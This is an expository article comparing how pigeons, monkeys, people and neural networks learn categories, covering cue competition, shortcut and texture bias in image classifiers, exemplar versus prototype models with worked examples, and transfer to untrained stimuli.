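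The model's elements don't stand for particular visual features, so it can predict how much control the shared features will have, but not whether the decisive one is a cat's face or its fur. The model also leaves out some of what pigeons learn. If pigeons learn the same response to two categories that look nothing alike, and then learn a new response to one of them, the new response often transfers to the other. Links from visual features to responses cannot produce this transfer, and Soto and Wasserman suggest that a separate process forms a common representation of the two categories.

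### One perfect feature among four imperfect ones

The rule predicts which features can share control, but animals trained on the same pictures may divide control among those features very differently. In *Focused and distributed*, Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) gave six pigeons a task they could solve perfectly in two ways. Each item was a ring of five colored circles. One circle always had the color of the correct category. Of the other four, three had that color and one, which varied from item to item, had the color of the other category. Each of these four circles therefore indicated the correct category 75% of the time, while the majority of the four always did.

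All six birds reached 90% correct, the fastest in five days and the slowest in 36. The experimenters then tested them on rings that separated the features and gave food for either choice.

| Test item | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Training items | 93% |
| Perfect feature alone | 80% |
| Four imperfect features alone | 58% |
| Perfect feature against three imperfect ones | 76% choosing by the perfect feature |

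On average, the perfect feature had the most control, but the birds differed greatly. When the features conflicted, one pigeon followed the perfect feature 94% of the time, another 53% and a third 36%. The third bird never pecked at the perfect feature, yet it had learned its training items to the same criterion as the others.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows how such differences could arise. Suppose a feature counts as positive if it points to the correct category and negative if it points to the other. If all five features are equally salient and start at zero, the perfect one ends with a strength of 0.5 and each of the others with 0.25. A training item then adds up to 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 1, the correct total. In a conflict item, one imperfect feature agrees with the perfect one and three disagree, so the total is 0.5 + 0.25 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, a tie. If the perfect feature is three times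 as salient as each of the others, the total is 0.5 in its favor. If it is only a third as salient, the total is 0.5 against it. Birds that happen to notice different parts of the ring could therefore reach a perfect score in training and still give opposite answers in the test.

Fixed saliences don't explain everything the birds did. Two of them first pecked at an imperfect feature and only later switched to the perfect one. The rule explains why they still had something to learn, since a bird that uses a single imperfect feature continues to make errors on a quarter of the trials. But Castro and colleagues found that both birds switched after their first test sessions, and suggest that seeing rings with some of the features missing prompted the switch. Many theories of learning allow for this by letting attention to a feature grow or shrink with experience, whereas αᵢ in the original rule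 is constant.

The researchers also warn against treating such variation as noise. Earlier work had suggested that a single feature tends to control pigeons' choices when the items are complex. Half of these birds did focus mainly on the perfect feature, but the other half spread their attention over several features.

### The same rule in a neural network

The Rescorla–Wagner rule has the form of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Take a single unit that multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products. If the correct output is λ, a standard measure of the unit's error is

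E = ½ (λ − Σ wⱼxⱼ)².

The slope of E with respect to the weight wᵢ is −xᵢ (λ − Σ wⱼxⱼ). Gradient descent moves each weight a small step η down the slope, which gives

Δwᵢ = η xᵢ (λ − Σ wⱼxⱼ).

A cue's strength Vᵢ is its contribution to the output, wᵢxᵢ. Multiplying both sides of the weight update by xᵢ gives ΔVᵢ = η xᵢ² (λ − ΣV). This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with η as the learning rate and xᵢ² as the salience. An input 1.7 times as large as another will overshadow it by about three to one, because 1.7² is about 3. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published the engineering version of the rule in 1960, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out the connection between the two versions in 1981.

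The usual loss of an image classifier, −log p, behaves similarly. With two categories and a single unit, its slope with respect to wᵢ is −(1 − p) xᵢ, where p is again the probability of the correct label. The factor 1 − p corresponds to the animal's prediction error. It is 0.5 when the network is at chance and 0.01 when p reaches 0.99, so each image then changes the weights only a fiftieth as much. Since p never quite reaches 1, the weight of a neglected feature keeps growing, but extremely slowly.

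*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2021) analyzes this effect. The term means that a network fails to learn some predictive features because it has already reduced its loss with others. The paper illustrates this with two groups of points that form interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlap enough that no straight line can separate them, the network learns their curved shape. When they are moved just far enough apart for a line to fit between them, the network learns a nearly straight boundary instead, even though a curved one would leave a wider margin between the groups. As a partial remedy, the researchers added a penalty on large output scores, which keeps the network from becoming so confident based on the first feature it learns.

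A deep network has no explicit αᵢ, but how easily a feature can be read out of the network before training is comparable. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on artificial images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks came to favor the feature that was easier to read out while their weights were still random. In some cases, an easier feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

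That last result goes beyond the animal rule. In a single linear unit, a feature that is sometimes wrong leaves errors, and with enough training those errors can shift control to a perfectly reliable feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2024) compared linear and nonlinear models directly. Linear models showed relatively little bias toward the easier, less reliable feature, but adding one layer of nonlinear units produced a clear bias. So although the same equation describes learning in a pigeon and in a single linear unit, a deep network can rely on easy features more than that equation implies.

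### Shortcuts and texture in image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers call a feature of this kind a shortcut. *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples comes from animal research. Rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the color of its walls, despite having poor color vision, were actually smelling the paint.

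An early medical case resembles the pigeons' reliance on backgrounds. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. A network could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly. About a third of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the others, so the hospital was a strong predictor of the diagnosis. A new-example test with X-rays from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

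The best-known shortcut is texture. In the 2018 experiment with the elephant-skinned cat, Geirhos and colleagues looked at answers that matched either the shape or the texture of the picture. People chose the shape in 96% of these cases, and a standard network of the time did so in 22%. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on images repainted with the textures of random paintings. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the network chose the shape 81% of the time. This result fits the cue-competition account, because the network was able to learn about shape and did so once the easier feature stopped reducing its errors.

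Later networks rely on texture much less. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported that a very large network chose the shape 87% of the time. In models that combine a vision network with a language model, the preference also depends on the language part. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov et al., 2025) found that such models tend to favor shape more than their vision networks do alone, and that the wording of the prompt can shift the preference somewhat.

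*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert and colleagues, 2025) disputed the original conclusion. A cue-conflict test forces a network to choose between two features, but the feature it doesn't choose may still be important when the two don't conflict. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They concluded that the older networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. They also found that networks for medical images depended more on color and networks for satellite images more on texture, much as pigeons rely on whatever separates the pictures they were trained on.

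A feature can also fail to control a network's choice even though the network has learned it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko et al., 2023) describes networks trained on pictures in which waterbirds nearly always appeared against water and land birds against land. These networks did poorly when the backgrounds changed. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the learned features into category scores, on a small set of pictures in which the background no longer indicated the type of bird. The network then did about as well as networks trained with much more complex methods, so its earlier layers must already have contained usable information about the birds.

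Soto and Wasserman similarly propose that training a pigeon mostly changes which visual features control its responses, and has little effect on its vision. If so, a learner that fails a transfer test may still be able to perceive the intended feature, and a fairly small amount of further training might get it to use that feature. But the further training has to include cases where the intended feature and the shortcut predict different answers, and to assemble those cases an engineer must first suspect what the shortcut is.

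## Do animals judge new cases by remembered examples or by an average?

Animals appear to do both, at different stages. Monkeys and pigeons new to a task tend to sort as if they had averaged the members of each category, but after long training they sort more as if they remembered individual members. Psychologists still dispute whether the early behavior involves an average, because a learner that stores only examples can behave in much the same way.

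Exemplar theory holds that a learner stores the individual examples it meets. Robert Nosofsky, who developed the theory's best-known mathematical model, writes on his home page that people classify objects by their similarity to stored examples. According to prototype theory, the learner compares new items with an average of the examples, called the prototype. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, illustrate the difference with vervet monkeys, which have an alarm call for eagles. An exemplar-based vervet would compare a bird overhead with each eagle it remembers, while a prototype-based vervet would compare it with its idea of a typical eagle.

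### The two formulas

Both theories need a measure of similarity, and both usually take it from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Shepard's law is that similarity falls exponentially with distance in a psychological space, where two items lie close together if the subject tends to confuse them or respond to them alike. For items x and y,

s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y)),

where d is the distance and c is the learner's sensitivity. With c = 1, each extra unit of distance multiplies the similarity by 0.37. A larger c makes similarity drop faster, so the learner treats nearby items as more distinct.

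Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the first influential exemplar model in 1978, and Nosofsky extended it into the generalized context model. The probability that the learner puts x in category A is the summed similarity of x to A's examples, divided by its summed similarity to all the examples:

P(A | x) = Σ s(x, a) / [Σ s(x, a) + Σ s(x, b)],

where a runs over the stored examples of A and b over those of B. When items differ in several features, d is usually a sum of the differences, each weighted by how much attention the learner pays to that feature. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each mismatch multiplies the similarity by a factor below 1. As *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* points out, this reproduces Medin and Schaffer's original rule, under which two items are very similar only if they match on every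 feature. A single mismatch with a factor of 0.1 keeps the similarity at or below 0.1, however well everything else matches.

The prototype version replaces each sum with one term. If m_A and m_B are the averages of the two categories, then

P(A | x) = s(x, m_A) / [s(x, m_A) + s(x, m_B)].

Suppose items vary along one dimension, such as size. Category A's training examples are at 1, 2 and 9, and category B's are at 5, 6 and 7, so the averages are 4 and 6. For a new item at 8.5, with c = 1, the A example at 9 contributes exp(−0.5) = 0.607, and the other two A examples contribute 0.002 together. B's three examples contribute 0.335. The exemplar model therefore gives A a probability of 0.609/0.944, or about 0.64. In the prototype model, the item is 4.5 from A's average and 2.5 from B's, so the similarities are 0.011 and 0.082, and the probability of A is 0.12.

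| New item | P(A), exemplar model | P(A), prototype model | Total similarity to the six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 8.5 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.00002 |

The models predict the same category at 1.5, which is among ordinary members of A. They predict different categories at 4, which is A's average but is closest to a B example, and everywhere beyond 8.5.

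### Confident answers about unfamiliar items

At 12 the total similarity is tiny, yet the exemplar model gives A a probability of 0.83, the same as for the training example at 9. Moving from 9 to 12 adds 3 to the distance from every example, which multiplies every similarity by exp(−3), or about 0.05. This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so it cancels. An item at 1,000 would also get 0.83. The prototype model also gives A a constant probability, 0.12, for every item above 6.

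The ratio therefore measures which category the item resembles more, but not whether it resembles either. That suits a forced-choice task, but it means an animal's consistent choices for a strange item aren't evidence that the item looked familiar.

An image classifier can also give the same probability, say 0.83, to an image much like the training images and to one unlike any of them. It usually turns its category scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, p_A = exp(z_A) / Σ exp(z), and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. To tell whether an image resembles the training images, an engineer has to record something besides the probabilities, such as the distance to the nearest training example.

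In practice, no system measures tiny similarities perfectly. In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) analyze systems in which similarity falls to a noise level beyond a certain distance. The choice probability then approaches ½ for an item far from both alternatives. If the learner in the example above registers any similarity below 0.01 as 0.01, the exemplar model's choice probability drops to 0.70 at 12 and to 0.50 at 20. So a learner with limited precision could become less certain far from its training examples, which the exact formula does not predict.

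### Why most transfer tests don't separate the theories

In the 1960s Michael Posner and Steven Keele trained people on dot patterns made by randomly shifting the dots of a hidden prototype. People later classified the prototype, which they had never seen, better than other new patterns. Averaging could explain this prototype-enhancement effect, but exemplar theory also predicts that people will classify the prototype well, because it has the greatest summed similarity to the training examples.

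Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, simulated a memory that stores each experience as a separate trace and never computes an average during learning. A cue activates every trace according to its similarity to the cue, and the simulation returns the traces' summed content. Given only a category's name, it returns something close to the category's prototype. The averaging happens at recall, but an observer can't tell from the answer alone whether it happened then or during learning.

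Testing animals on new examples also fails to separate the two theories. Most new cats resemble both the remembered cats and the average cat, so the pigeons' success with new photographs fits either theory. The pigeons transferred better after training on 12 pictures per category than on one, but this fits both theories too, since more examples give a better average and more chances of a close match. Soto and Wasserman's common-elements model explains that result without stored examples or an average.

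*Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) argues that exemplar and prototype theories are technically almost the same and differ only in how many points represent a category. On that view, many options lie between them, such as using two or three averages for a varied category.

Experimenters can distinguish animals that judge only by remembered examples from those that judge only by an average in three ways. They can measure how steeply acceptance rises toward the center of a category, train animals on exceptions that look like members of the other category, or use two categories with identical averages.

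### Steep gradients in monkeys

Suppose the training examples surround the prototype in many directions, each at distance r. A new item that matches the prototype is at distance zero from a stored average. But no item can be close to all the examples at once, and even one that matches the prototype is r away from each. As new items get closer to the prototype, an exemplar learner's acceptance of them should therefore level off, while a prototype learner's should keep rising.

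*Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* tested this reasoning with people's ratings of how similar pairs of dot patterns looked. The study found that comparisons with the surrounding examples produce a flat gradient and a small prototype-enhancement effect, while comparisons with the center produce a steep gradient.

Smith's group then taught macaques ten families of random shapes in each of two experiments. The monkeys indicated whether each shape belonged to the family they were learning. They accepted the prototypes about as often as possible, with no sign of leveling off. The exemplar model's predictions were off by about ten percentage points for many of the shapes, and Smith's group could not fix the model with further simulations. The prototype model fitted the data closely.

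The exemplar theorists Zaki and Nosofsky, in *A high-distortion enhancement effect in the prototype-learning paradigm*, attribute such gradients in people to learning during the test. If a test includes many items close to the prototype, a learner that keeps storing examples soon has many of these in memory, and its gradient becomes steep. The same could happen in monkeys that see many near-prototype shapes over long sessions. Withholding feedback wouldn't fully prevent this, because a learner can store what it sees even when it gets no reward.

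Jackdaws provide weaker evidence for averaging. In *Jackdaws form categorical prototypes based on experience with category exemplars*, Apostel, Hahn and Rose (2023) trained two birds on new categories of patterns made of eight colored spheres. In some sessions the birds saw each category's prototype from the first trial and then less and less typical members. In others they saw a wide range of members from the start, and no pattern served as a sample in more than two successive blocks of trials. The researchers concluded that the birds relied mainly on a general representation of the category in both cases. Frequent new patterns make it harder to succeed by memorizing any one of them, but a bird could also have done well by summing a new pattern's similarity to many patterns it had seen briefly.

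### Learning the exceptions

The training example at 9 in the worked example is an exception, since it belongs to A but lies closer to B's average. The prototype model assigns it to A with probability 1/(1 + exp(2c)). That is below ½ for every positive c, so a pure prototype learner will misclassify it more than half the time, however long the learner trains.

Cook and Smith (2006), in *Stages of Abstraction and Exemplar Memorization in Pigeon Category Learning*, used such exceptions with five pigeons and eight people. Each category's prototype had six typical colors. Ordinary members had five of them, and exceptions had only one, so the exceptions looked like members of the other category. Early in training, both species became accurate on the prototypes but stayed below chance on the exceptions. Their accuracy on the exceptions rose sharply later. Cook and Smith concluded that pigeons,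 like people, move from abstraction to memorizing examples.

Macaques took much longer in a similar task with shapes. Two of the three monkeys eventually learned the four exceptions, but the third still hadn't after about 15,000 attempts at them, plus thousands of correction trials.

Accuracy on exceptions strongly influences which theory seems to fit. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, a 2026 commentary on experiments with people, makes this point about a reported switch from exemplars to prototypes. The exemplar model's advantage shrank because accuracy on the exceptions fell. The commentary notes that the prototype model always predicts poor accuracy on exceptions, whereas the exemplar model's prediction depends on its sensitivity parameter, c.

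The table gives each model's probability of the correct answer for A's three training examples in the worked example. The last column adds a parameter, γ, which modelers often include to represent how decisively a subject responds. The model in that column raises each category's total similarity to the power γ before the division.

| Training example | Prototype, c = 1 | Exemplar, c = 1 | Exemplar, c = 0.2 | Exemplar, c = 0.2 and γ = 5 |
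|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 9 (exception) | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

With low sensitivity, the exemplar model also gets the exception wrong, but it is not very accurate on the ordinary members either. Smith and colleagues reject it for early learning roughly because it makes the differences between typical items and exceptions too small. With γ = 5, however, the model does well on the ordinary members and badly on the exception without storing any average. An apparent shift from abstraction to memorization could therefore be a rise in sensitivity (c) as the animal learns to tell the items apart. To rule this out, a researcher needs an independent measure of how similar the items look to the animal.

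### Is exemplar memory a weak strategy?

Smith and colleagues argue that animals judge new cases by an average, even well beyond the early stages of learning. They gave macaques an exclusive-or task, in which two features determine the category only in combination. For instance, black triangles and white squares might be in category A, and white triangles and black squares in category B. Both categories have the same average, so the average doesn't help and the monkey has to remember four items. After thousands of trials, the macaques had reached only 75% correct.

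They also argue that averaging works better in most natural categories. In one of Smith's simulations, virtual monkeys that used prototypes classified 84% of items correctly, compared with 80% for those that used exemplars. Geometry helps explain this. Suppose every member of a category differs from the true prototype by a random distortion of length r, in a space with many dimensions. Any two distortions are then nearly at right angles, so a new member is about 1.41r from any one stored example. Its distance from the average of n examples is about r√(1 + 1/n), which is 1.22r for two examples and 1.05r for ten. The average is closer because the distortions of individual examples partly cancel. Smith found that even the average of two examples was a better standard than the two examples separately.

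Exemplar theorists reply that most of the monkeys did eventually learn the exceptions. They add that most logically possible categories have no useful average, so an animal limited to averages would be poorly equipped. Smith and colleagues answer that only categories found in nature affect survival, and that eagles and snakes are coherent groups. They consider a monkey's first assumptions more revealing than its final accuracy, because a monkey in the wild would not survive thousands of mistakes about eagles.

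The macaques' 75% is consistent with exemplar memory, since a pure prototype learner would have scored 50%. If each mismatched feature multiplies the similarity between two items by s, the exemplar model predicts an accuracy of (1 + s²)/(1 + s)² in this task, which is 75% when s is about 0.17. The model also predicts that the task will be hard whenever the items look alike. Pigeons memorize arbitrary groups of photographs fairly quickly, perhaps because photographs have many more distinguishing details than four items built from two features. Animals may remember individual items quite well if they can easily tell them apart.

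The human evidence for exemplar theory also has problems. Much of it comes from a single set of categories, with five training items in one category and four in the other, which researchers have used in more than 30 experiments. Zubek and Kuncheva report Smith and John Paul Minda's objection that such small sets of ambiguous items bear little resemblance to natural categories. In one experiment, only 36 of 96 people got through all nine items without an error even once in 32 attempts. Researchers also usually judged models by how well they fitted the responses already collected, which favors flexible models, rather than by how well they predicted new responses.

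Smith and colleagues conclude that animals need several systems: exemplars for categories with few members, such as the individuals in a troop; prototypes for large, coherent categories; and, in at least some species, rules. They cite recordings from monkeys by Evan Antzoulatos and Earl Miller. When the monkeys had only a few examples to learn, activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning by reward, predicted their choices earlier than activity in the prefrontal cortex did. As the number of examples grew, the order reversed. Nosofsky has argued that a single exemplar system can produce many of the behavioral differences if its attention and sensitivity change with the task. The recordings are harder to explain that way, although a change of brain region doesn't by itself show what the monkeys stored.

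### Six ways to divide eight items

In 1961, Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins devised tasks that separate several of these possibilities. Eight items vary in three features with two values each, such as size, color and shape, and the experimenter divides them into two groups of four in one of six basic ways. In Type 1, a single feature determines the group. In Type 2, an exclusive-or of two features determines the group, and the third feature is irrelevant. In Type 4, members of a group have at least two of its three typical features, so comparing items with each group's average works well. Type 6 has no simpler solution than learning each item.

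If an exemplar learner attended equally to all three features and each mismatch halved the similarity between two items, its average accuracy on the training items would be 67% for Type 1, 63% for Type 4, 56% for Type 2 and 52% for Type 6. A prototype learner would score 50% on Types 2 and 6, because the two categories have the same average. People, however, usually find Type 2 easier than Type 4, and psychologists have often taken this as a sign that people use rules.

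In *Pigeon category learning*, Navarro, Jani and Wasserman (2019) trained pigeons on all six types concurrently. As a group, the birds did worse as the structure became more complex, and their generally weak performance on Type 2 gave no evidence that they used rules. Individual birds differed considerably. Two extensions of ALCOVE could account for these differences. ALCOVE is a version of the exemplar model that uses its errors to adjust the attention to each feature and the links from examples to categories. This modeling suggested that some features were easier to tell apart than others. A bird can therefore find one task harder than another with the same logical structure, depending on which features matter.

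Navarro and colleagues group pigeons with monkeys as species that solve these tasks by physical appearance alone. But monkeys may be an intermediate case, because Smith and colleagues report that macaques, unlike pigeons, learn a rule-based task faster than a matched information-integration task.

### Measuring similarity before predicting categories

If researchers can choose the similarities after seeing an animal's answers, either theory can fit many different results. Psychological scaling reduces that freedom by using a separate set of judgments to place the items in a space, where items that the subject often confuses are close together. Soto and Wasserman describe an early use with pigeons, in which Olga Lazareva and colleagues estimated the similarities among four categories of objects and could predict from them whether the birds would learn a broad grouping or its narrower categories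 faster. The broad grouping was easier when the two categories in it looked alike.

Orr, Wasserman and Nosofsky (2026), in *A psychological-scaling approach to unraveling the nature of Pigeons' categorization*, applied the method to individual images of rocks from geological categories that were hard to tell apart. Pigeons judged whether pairs of images were the same or different, and the researchers used the birds' performance to build a high-dimensional similarity space. They then used this space in a model of associative learning to predict how pigeons would sort the same images into categories. The model accurately described both which categories the birds confused with each other and their same-or-different judgments.

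The pigeons' space was surprisingly similar to one that researchers had already derived for people, but the differences were crucial for explaining the details of the birds' sorting. A researcher using human similarities would therefore have mispredicted some of the birds' errors and might have blamed the learning model. *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning in a high-dimensional natural-science category domain* had already shown that an exemplar model with a similar kind of space predicted people's confusions.

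The pigeon results are strong evidence that similarity measured in one task carries over to another. They are less decisive about whether pigeons use exemplars or prototypes, because a prototype model could use the same similarity space. A stricter test would use the measured distances to choose new items for which the two models make different predictions, like those at 4 and 8.5 in the worked example.

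### Averages and examples in neural networks

A neural network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, h, and its last layer, called the readout, converts h into category scores. Psychologists' formulas can describe the readout. A prototype-like readout compares h with one reference point for each category, while an exemplar-like readout compares h with the stored lists for many training images.

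The last layer of a standard classifier has the prototype-like form. If similarity depends on squared distance, the score for category A is

−‖h − m_A‖² = −‖h‖² + 2m_A · h − ‖m_A‖².

The term −‖h‖² is the same for every category, so it cancels when the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The rest of each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, which is what a standard last layer computes. The trained weights don't necessarily match the true category averages, but each category still has only one set of weights.

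A network can still memorize, because its earlier layers can move an exception, such as the A example at 9, close to the other A examples, where a single reference point will classify it correctly. So an engineer can't infer from the form of the last layer that the whole network has learned an average.

The simplest exemplar-like readout is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a new item the label of the closest stored example. Engineers often store only some of the examples. Zubek and Kuncheva describe two classic methods for choosing them, which have opposite effects on exceptions. Condensing keeps enough examples to classify all the training items correctly, so it tends to keep those near the boundary. Error editing deletes examples whose neighbors have a different label, because they may be mistakes. In the worked example, condensing has to keep the A example at 9, so a new item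 at 12 is labeled A. Error editing based on the single nearest neighbor deletes the example at 9, so the item at 12 is labeled B. The correct label depends on whether the example at 9 was a labeling error or a real member of the intended category.

For ordinary photographs, the choice of readout may matter less than the choice of features. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models*, collected more than 500,000 judgments from people who sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories. They represented the photographs with features from several computer-vision methods and applied prototype and exemplar models to them. The choice of features had a large effect on how well the models predicted people's answers, but in the high-dimensional spaces that worked best, prototype models did about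 as well as exemplar models. Because the photographs showed familiar categories, the result leaves open how the two readouts would compare on items far from the training examples, where the worked example suggests they can differ most.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also make exemplar-like comparisons. Their attention mechanism scores how well the current item matches others in the input, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. If the other items were labeled examples and the mechanism passed on only their labels, it would compute the exemplar formula with a different measure of similarity. A language model could therefore classify a new case by comparing it with labeled examples in its prompt, although its other layers may do something different.

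Networks also face a trade-off in how broadly they treat items as similar. Nurisso and colleagues analyze a simplified system that treats all items within a certain distance as equally similar and everything farther away as not similar. The average share of the space within that distance is b. In a uniform space, the system picks which of two items is closer to a new one with probability ½ + b − b², and recognizes which of two items it is seeing again with probability 1 − b/2. At b = 0.1 these are 59% and 95%, and at b = 0.5 both are 75%. Raising b up to 0.5 therefore improves judgments about new items but makes individual items harder to tell apart. The researchers found the same limits in a small trained network, an image network and models that combine vision with language.

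## What happens when a test case lies outside the trained range?

The result depends mainly on which features take new values. People still categorize almost perfectly when the new values are on a feature irrelevant to the category, and pigeons generalize partially. Both often fail when the features that determine the category take new values, and pigeons sometimes assign the new items to the opposite category. Most of the evidence comes from two tasks that psychologists designed to test whether a learner follows a rule.

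### Striped discs, with and without a rule

The items in these tasks are discs filled with light and dark stripes. The discs differ in the width and tilt of their stripes. Experimenters put each feature on a scale from 0 to 100, so every disc is a point on a square chart.

In a rule-based task, one dimension is enough to sort the discs. For example, discs with a width value below 50 might belong to category A and the rest to category B, whatever their tilt. In an information-integration task, the learner must combine both dimensions. Category A might contain the discs whose tilt value is higher than their width value, so the boundary runs along the diagonal of the chart. Edmunds, Inkster and colleagues (2020) point out in *Absence of cross-modality analogical transfer in perceptual categorization* that a rule comparing how many bars a disc has with how upright they are sounds nonsensical,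 and people are unlikely to think of it.

Experimenters turn one task into the other by rotating the points on the chart by 45°. Rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged, so the categories are equally compact and equally far apart in both tasks. A learner that could not separate width from tilt would find the two tasks equally hard. People, for example, cannot easily attend to a color's brightness separately from its saturation. If a learner does better on the rule-based task, it must be treating the two dimensions separately.

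Edmunds and colleagues argue that the two tasks are not fully matched, because the rule-based task requires attention to one dimension and the other task requires attention to two. A learner might therefore find the rule-based task easier because there is less to attend to, even if it has no special ability to form rules.

### Primates learn the rule-based task faster

In *Implicit and Explicit Categorization*, Smith, Berg and colleagues brought together experiments on people, macaques, capuchin monkeys and pigeons. The three primate species did better on the rule-based task, while the pigeons learned both tasks equally quickly. The pigeon figures in the table come from a later experiment that also found no reliable difference between the tasks, reported by Qadri, Ashby and colleagues in *Testing analogical rule transfer in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

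| Learners | Measure | Rule-based | Information-integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | Correct over 600 trials | 96% | 80% |
| 6 macaques | Correct over all trials | 84% | 71% |
| 4 capuchins | Correct late in training | 84% | 69% |
| 7 pigeons | Average sessions to criterion | 31 | 28 |

The primates' preference for a single dimension sometimes lowered their scores. In the information-integration task, people who based their answers on one dimension scored 70%, compared with 82% for the others. Four of the six macaques also relied wholly or almost wholly on one dimension in that task, although it earned them less food. One capuchin, Logan, did the same with bar width. He then reached 93% in a rule-based task in which only tilt mattered, so he was not simply fixed on bar width.

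Gregory Ashby and colleagues explain the human results with a theory called COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"). According to COVIS, people have an explicit system that tests rules about single dimensions and an implicit system that slowly links responses to regions of the chart. The macaques' results suggest that an animal can favor single dimensions without language. The pigeons' results suggest that pigeons have only the implicit system.

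### A pigeon model with no rules

Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, tested whether association alone could explain how pigeons learn these tasks. Their computer model has only two mechanisms, stimulus generalization and error correction. Each disc activates the units for its part of the chart and, more weakly, the units for similar discs. Each unit has a link to each category, and the model responds according to which category gets more support from the active units. It then changes those units' links in proportion to its error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The model has two free parameters and cannot choose a dimension or form a rule.

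The most informative test came from an experiment that O'Donoghue and colleagues had reported earlier. Pigeons trained until they were 85% correct on both categories in two consecutive sessions, and then the experimenters changed the category boundary. In the rule-based task, for instance, tilt might now determine the category instead of bar width. Some of the new discs lay in parts of the chart where the birds had already trained, and others lay outside them.

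| Part of the chart | Accuracy at first | Accuracy later |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new answers agree | High | Stayed high |
| No earlier training | Near chance | Rose gradually |
| Old and new answers conflict | Well below chance | Rose gradually |

A learner that had found the new rule should have improved at the same high rate in all three parts. The information-integration task has no simple rule, so even an animal that can use rules should show the pattern in the table. The pigeons and the model showed this pattern in both tasks. Turner and Wasserman concluded that pigeons learn such categories by association, without explicit rules.

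Associative learning sometimes generalizes beyond the training data. In another task, the two categories formed rings on the chart, one inside the other. After training, the pigeons were more accurate on discs from just outside the outer ring and from inside the inner ring than on discs from the trained rings. On discs from the gap between the rings, they were only about 60% correct.

Psychologists call this effect peak shift, and the model reproduced it. A disc on the outer ring also activates some units that the bird's training has linked to the inner category. A disc slightly farther out activates fewer of those units, so the response to it is clearer. A test case slightly outside the trained range can therefore be easier to categorize than one inside it, if it lies farther from the other category.

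Turner and Wasserman tried only one associative model, and they acknowledge that pigeons might use more sophisticated strategies under other conditions. Their boundary test also provides little evidence about items far from the training data, because much of the new area overlapped the old.

### Tests in an untrained part of the chart

In *Analogical transfer in perceptual categorization* (2012), Casale, Roeder and Ashby trained people on discs from one part of the chart and tested them on discs from another, with the category boundary extended in a straight line. People who had learned the rule-based task transferred almost perfectly in all three experiments, while those who had learned the information-integration task showed no transfer.

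Qadri and colleagues repeated the test with eight pigeons, four in each task. One bird never learned the rule-based task, despite 100 extra sessions. The other seven then saw 72 discs from the untrained part of the chart, mixed in with familiar ones over six sessions. Either choice earned food on the test discs, so the birds got no feedback on them.

The three birds trained on the rule-based task scored 63.9%, 63.9% and 80.6%. All three were above chance, and the best bird did about as well as on familiar discs. The four trained on the information-integration task scored 31.9%, 41.7%, 45.8% and 47.2%. The lowest score was reliably below chance, and the other three did not differ from chance. The pigeons had learned the two tasks at the same speed, but they transferred differently, as people do.

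Macaques' results depended on the feedback. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which every answer, including answers to discs from the new region, brought a reward or a penalty. Macaques that had learned the rule-based task kept their high accuracy. Those that had learned the information-integration task became less accurate and needed more trials to recover. But an animal that gets feedback in the new region may just be relearning the category, which is quick when the category is simple.

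Alexandria Zakrzewski, Barbara Church and David Smith withheld direct feedback on the transfer items in *The transfer of category knowledge by Macaques (Macaca mulatta) and humans* (2018). Smith and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which participants complete a block of trials without feedback, then receive all the rewards for their correct answers, followed by all the penalties for their errors. This lets experimenters include a few unfamiliar items in the block without revealing which answers were right. In the 2018 experiment, people's rules transferred flawlessly, but the two monkeys' did not. According to Qadri and colleagues, the monkeys' accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, much as it did in two of the three pigeons.

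| Learners | Feedback in the new region | After the rule-based task | After the information-integration task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2018 | None on individual items | No drop | Weak transfer |
| Macaques, earlier test | After every answer | No drop | Drop, then relearning |
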